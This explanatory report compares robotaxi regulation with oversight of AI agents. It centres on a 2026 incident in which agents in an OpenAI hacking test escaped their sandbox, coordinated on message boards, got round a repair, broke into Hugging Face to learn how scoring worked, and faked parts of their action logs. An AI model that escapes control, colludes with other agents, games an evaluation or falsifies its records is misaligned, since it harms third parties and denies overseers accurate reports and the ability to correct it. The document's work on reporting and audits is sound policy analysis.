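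Robotaxis and general AI agents are most alike in how they are updated. When a developer hosts a model, one copy's failure is evidence about all the copies, and one fix can reach them all. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. Agents that communicate can also pass bad behavior to each other without an update, which robotaxis don't do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

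In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents stuck on the test's hardest tasks found ways to reach the internet and each other. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them pass. No human told them to do this. Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

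OpenAI's account of the episode came out in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Nothing |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing; agents got round the repair | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent | Nothing |
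| 19–21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity | Its models had attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | OpenAI's review continued | The agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| Early August | OpenAI staff spoke at a security conference | The agents had worked together through message boards |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | A full timeline, including the signs in May |
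| 4–5 September | Outside researchers described about 17,000 posts by agents on a dormant German wiki | It had not publicly disclosed that episode |

OpenAI also gave access to outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

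METR also revised OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had faked small parts of the log of their actions.

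The investigation was narrow in scope. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

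On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". The state wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

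OpenAI disputes these allegations. In the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), its spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

### OpenAI's disclosure and Cruise's

OpenAI disclosed its worst incident much faster than Cruise did. It publicly named its own models a day after connecting them to the attack, whereas Cruise knew about the dragging within hours and did not mention it to the DMV. OpenAI also published facts that reflect badly on it, such as its team's observations in May. Cruise admitted filing a false report, and California has not accused OpenAI of filing one.

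OpenAI's record on its less serious incidents is weaker. The wiki episode became public because outside researchers reconstructed deleted pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) then reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, and that outsiders had again been the ones to discover it. If California's figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents.

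OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as a research question to write up in publications. It also said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI's explanation resembles Luu's view that Cruise's conduct was normal for the software industry, but Cruise broke a legal duty to disclose, and OpenAI may not have had one.

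California also had less power over OpenAI. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. Bonta's office sued almost four months after OpenAI's first disclosure, and it still has to persuade a judge before OpenAI must change anything.

### Incident reports

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The requirement is binding but covers very little. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold".

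*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, and one of those requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By contrast, a robotaxi company generally has to report a crash likely to cause more than $1,000 in damage. The fourth category requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to bring it out, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. They wrote before METR found the faked records, which strengthen the evidence of deception but add little evidence that the other conditions were met.

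Even for reportable incidents, the statute requires little information. As reproduced by Counsel Stack, it requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A report as incomplete as Cruise's first one could contain all four. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that a better report might include details such as the tools an agent used and its written reasoning, which can help identify the cause.

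New York and Illinois define critical incidents the same way California does. The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. It is less clear that this requirement covers a model like the main one in this attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

Of the four practices, reporting seems the easiest to transfer, because it doesn't require anyone to agree on how safe an agent should be. Officials could receive too many trivial reports, and a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report less urgent incidents periodically and in aggregate. The rules may still change. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once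 fought*), and in September the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### Permission in steps

Robotaxi companies earn permission gradually, and the DMV was able to take away Waymo's permission to drive on freeways without closing its whole service. An agent could earn permission in a similar way, first to read files, then to make changes that a person approves, and then to work alone on a limited system.

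No American law requires these steps. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, but each company writes its own. OpenAI's restrictions on itself come closest to a partial ban. It shut down the model most responsible for the attack, paused some training, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also said staff must pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These measures may be good, but OpenAI can relax them whenever it likes, just as Waymo can end its voluntary freeway pause outside California.

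A partial ban also needs a clear boundary. Everyone can tell whether a car is on a freeway. A ban on internet access is nearly as clear for an agent, though the July agents went online without permission. A ban on "risky tasks" would be almost impossible to enforce. Limits on what an agent can access are therefore likely to carry over better than limits on what it may attempt.

### Outside checks on a fix

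OpenAI's repair in early July failed even faster than Waymo's freeway update. OpenAI closed the route it knew about and resumed testing, but agents had found another by 8 July. The repair also did not change the agents' underlying behaviour. OpenAI later found that its training may have rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

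When Waymo's cars kept passing school buses, NHTSA could open a recall query to check the repair. No agency has an equivalent process for AI agents, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew there was a repair to check. The Decoder reported that METR had argued independent investigations should examine whether a developer's planned remedies address the root causes. But METR's agreement with OpenAI left that question out.

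Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with privileged access, could help fill the gap. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

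Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

No law requires these arrangements. The accord is voluntary, the companies chose to invite their evaluators, and SB 53 doesn't require an auditor. Embedded evaluators may still learn more about an AI company than NHTSA learns about Waymo, since NHTSA can't routinely rerun Waymo's software tests. But NHTSA can open a query even if Waymo objects, while an evaluator who depends on an invitation has a reason to be tactful, as METR admitted.

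### Failure rates

California's figure of more than 80 incidents, like a count of robotaxi crashes without mileage, doesn't show how often incidents happen. It could describe a reckless company or one that runs a very large number of tests and looks carefully for problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation. It collects more than 100 cases of cheating on METR's own tasks and 24 incidents from public sources, but companies choose which incidents to make public, so the total can't be turned into a rate.

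Even with a denominator, the rate would depend heavily on the tasks. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. A company could make its agents look much better behaved by removing the unsolved tasks, without changing the agents.

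An agent's behavior also depends on the setting it runs in. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. That is reassuring for customers, but the July agents ran in a different setting.

A single figure like Waymo's injury crashes per million miles is unlikely to work for AI agents. Rates for specific situations are more promising, just as the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars illegally pass would be more informative than their overall crash rate. A developer could report how often its agents, when given an impossible task, stop and say it can't be done, and outsiders could repeat the test. No law requires developers to publish such a rate.

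### Trust after an agent's mistake

There is little experimental evidence on how people's trust changes after a language-model agent fails. The chatbot study *Who's Sorry Now* comes closest. Users preferred apologies that explained the mistake, which is consistent with the findings on robots, but this doesn't show whether they would hand over the next task. The study also doesn't establish whether trust in an agent drops sharply and then recovers, as it did in Lee and Moray's simulated plant.

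Trust in agents may develop differently, because operators in the plant saw its faults, while an agent's user often sees only the finished work. In Guo and Yang's model, trust settles at the success rate the user observes if successes and failures are weighted equally. If an agent fails at 10% of its tasks and the user notices only half of those failures, trust settles at 95% instead of 90%. Users may therefore be more likely to overtrust agents than passengers are to overtrust robotaxis, since a passenger would probably notice a crash.

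Distrust may also spread differently with AI agents. Muir and Moray's operators could distrust one component and still rely on another. But an agent may use the same model to answer a user's email and manage their files, so a mistake in one task is some evidence about its reliability in the other, though it is hard to know how much. A researcher could test whether distrust spreads by showing half of a group an agent's hidden error in one kind of task, then measuring how much of another kind each half delegates.

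### Where the analogy is weakest

Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records, which robotaxis don't do. This undermines all four practices, since each relies on accurate records. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the earlier example, passing an independent test raised the chance that a fault had been fixed from 50% to 82%, because only 20% of unfixed systems passed. If 70% of unfixed agents could recognise the test and behave well during it, a pass would raise the chance only to 56%.

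Developers can partly address this concern by keeping records where agents can't alter them, and agents also leave evidence that robotaxis don't. The July agents wrote out their reasoning and often stated plainly that an action was outside their task. OpenAI says its current monitoring of such reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, that claim rests on the company's own retrospective test, and future agents may reveal less in what they write.

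A second objection is that some harms can't be undone. Regulators could learn from the Cruise crash because it injured one person and they could stop the cars afterward. An agent that disabled a hospital network or helped to release a pathogen might leave no such opportunity. Good statistics wouldn't solve this problem. By the rule used for robotaxi deaths, a developer would need 3 million tasks without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that disasters occur in fewer than one task in a million. Even that sample might include few of the unusual situations in which agents go wrong.

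Robotaxi regulators sometimes act before any harm occurs. The DMV banned Waymo from freeways over incursions that had injured nobody. Officials could likewise treat the Hugging Face attack as a near miss that justifies limits, and require human approval before an agent takes any irreversible action. This is sensible, although an agent that can escape a sandbox might also bypass an approval step.

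The most serious objection is that AI models change a great deal in the time regulators can take to gain new powers. After the Cruise crash, the DMV took two and a half years to gain a penalty milder than suspension. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after members of Congress called the dangers behind it "hypothetical". The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

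*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the opposite risk, that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence first. That plan is reasonable, but it fails if the most informative incident of the year falls outside the reporting rules. Robotaxis also show that regulation doesn't always come too late, since California required permits before any driverless car carried a paying passenger. The state's later rules improved that permit system, whereas AI agents have no such system to improve.

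Regulators probably still have time to learn from minor failures, provided that companies report them and agents don't become much better at hiding them. Warnings have been frequent so far. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days of its announcement, and California counts dozens more at OpenAI alone in its complaint. However, one of METR's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence, in a personal capacity, that the warning from OpenAI's breakout "might be the last one we get".
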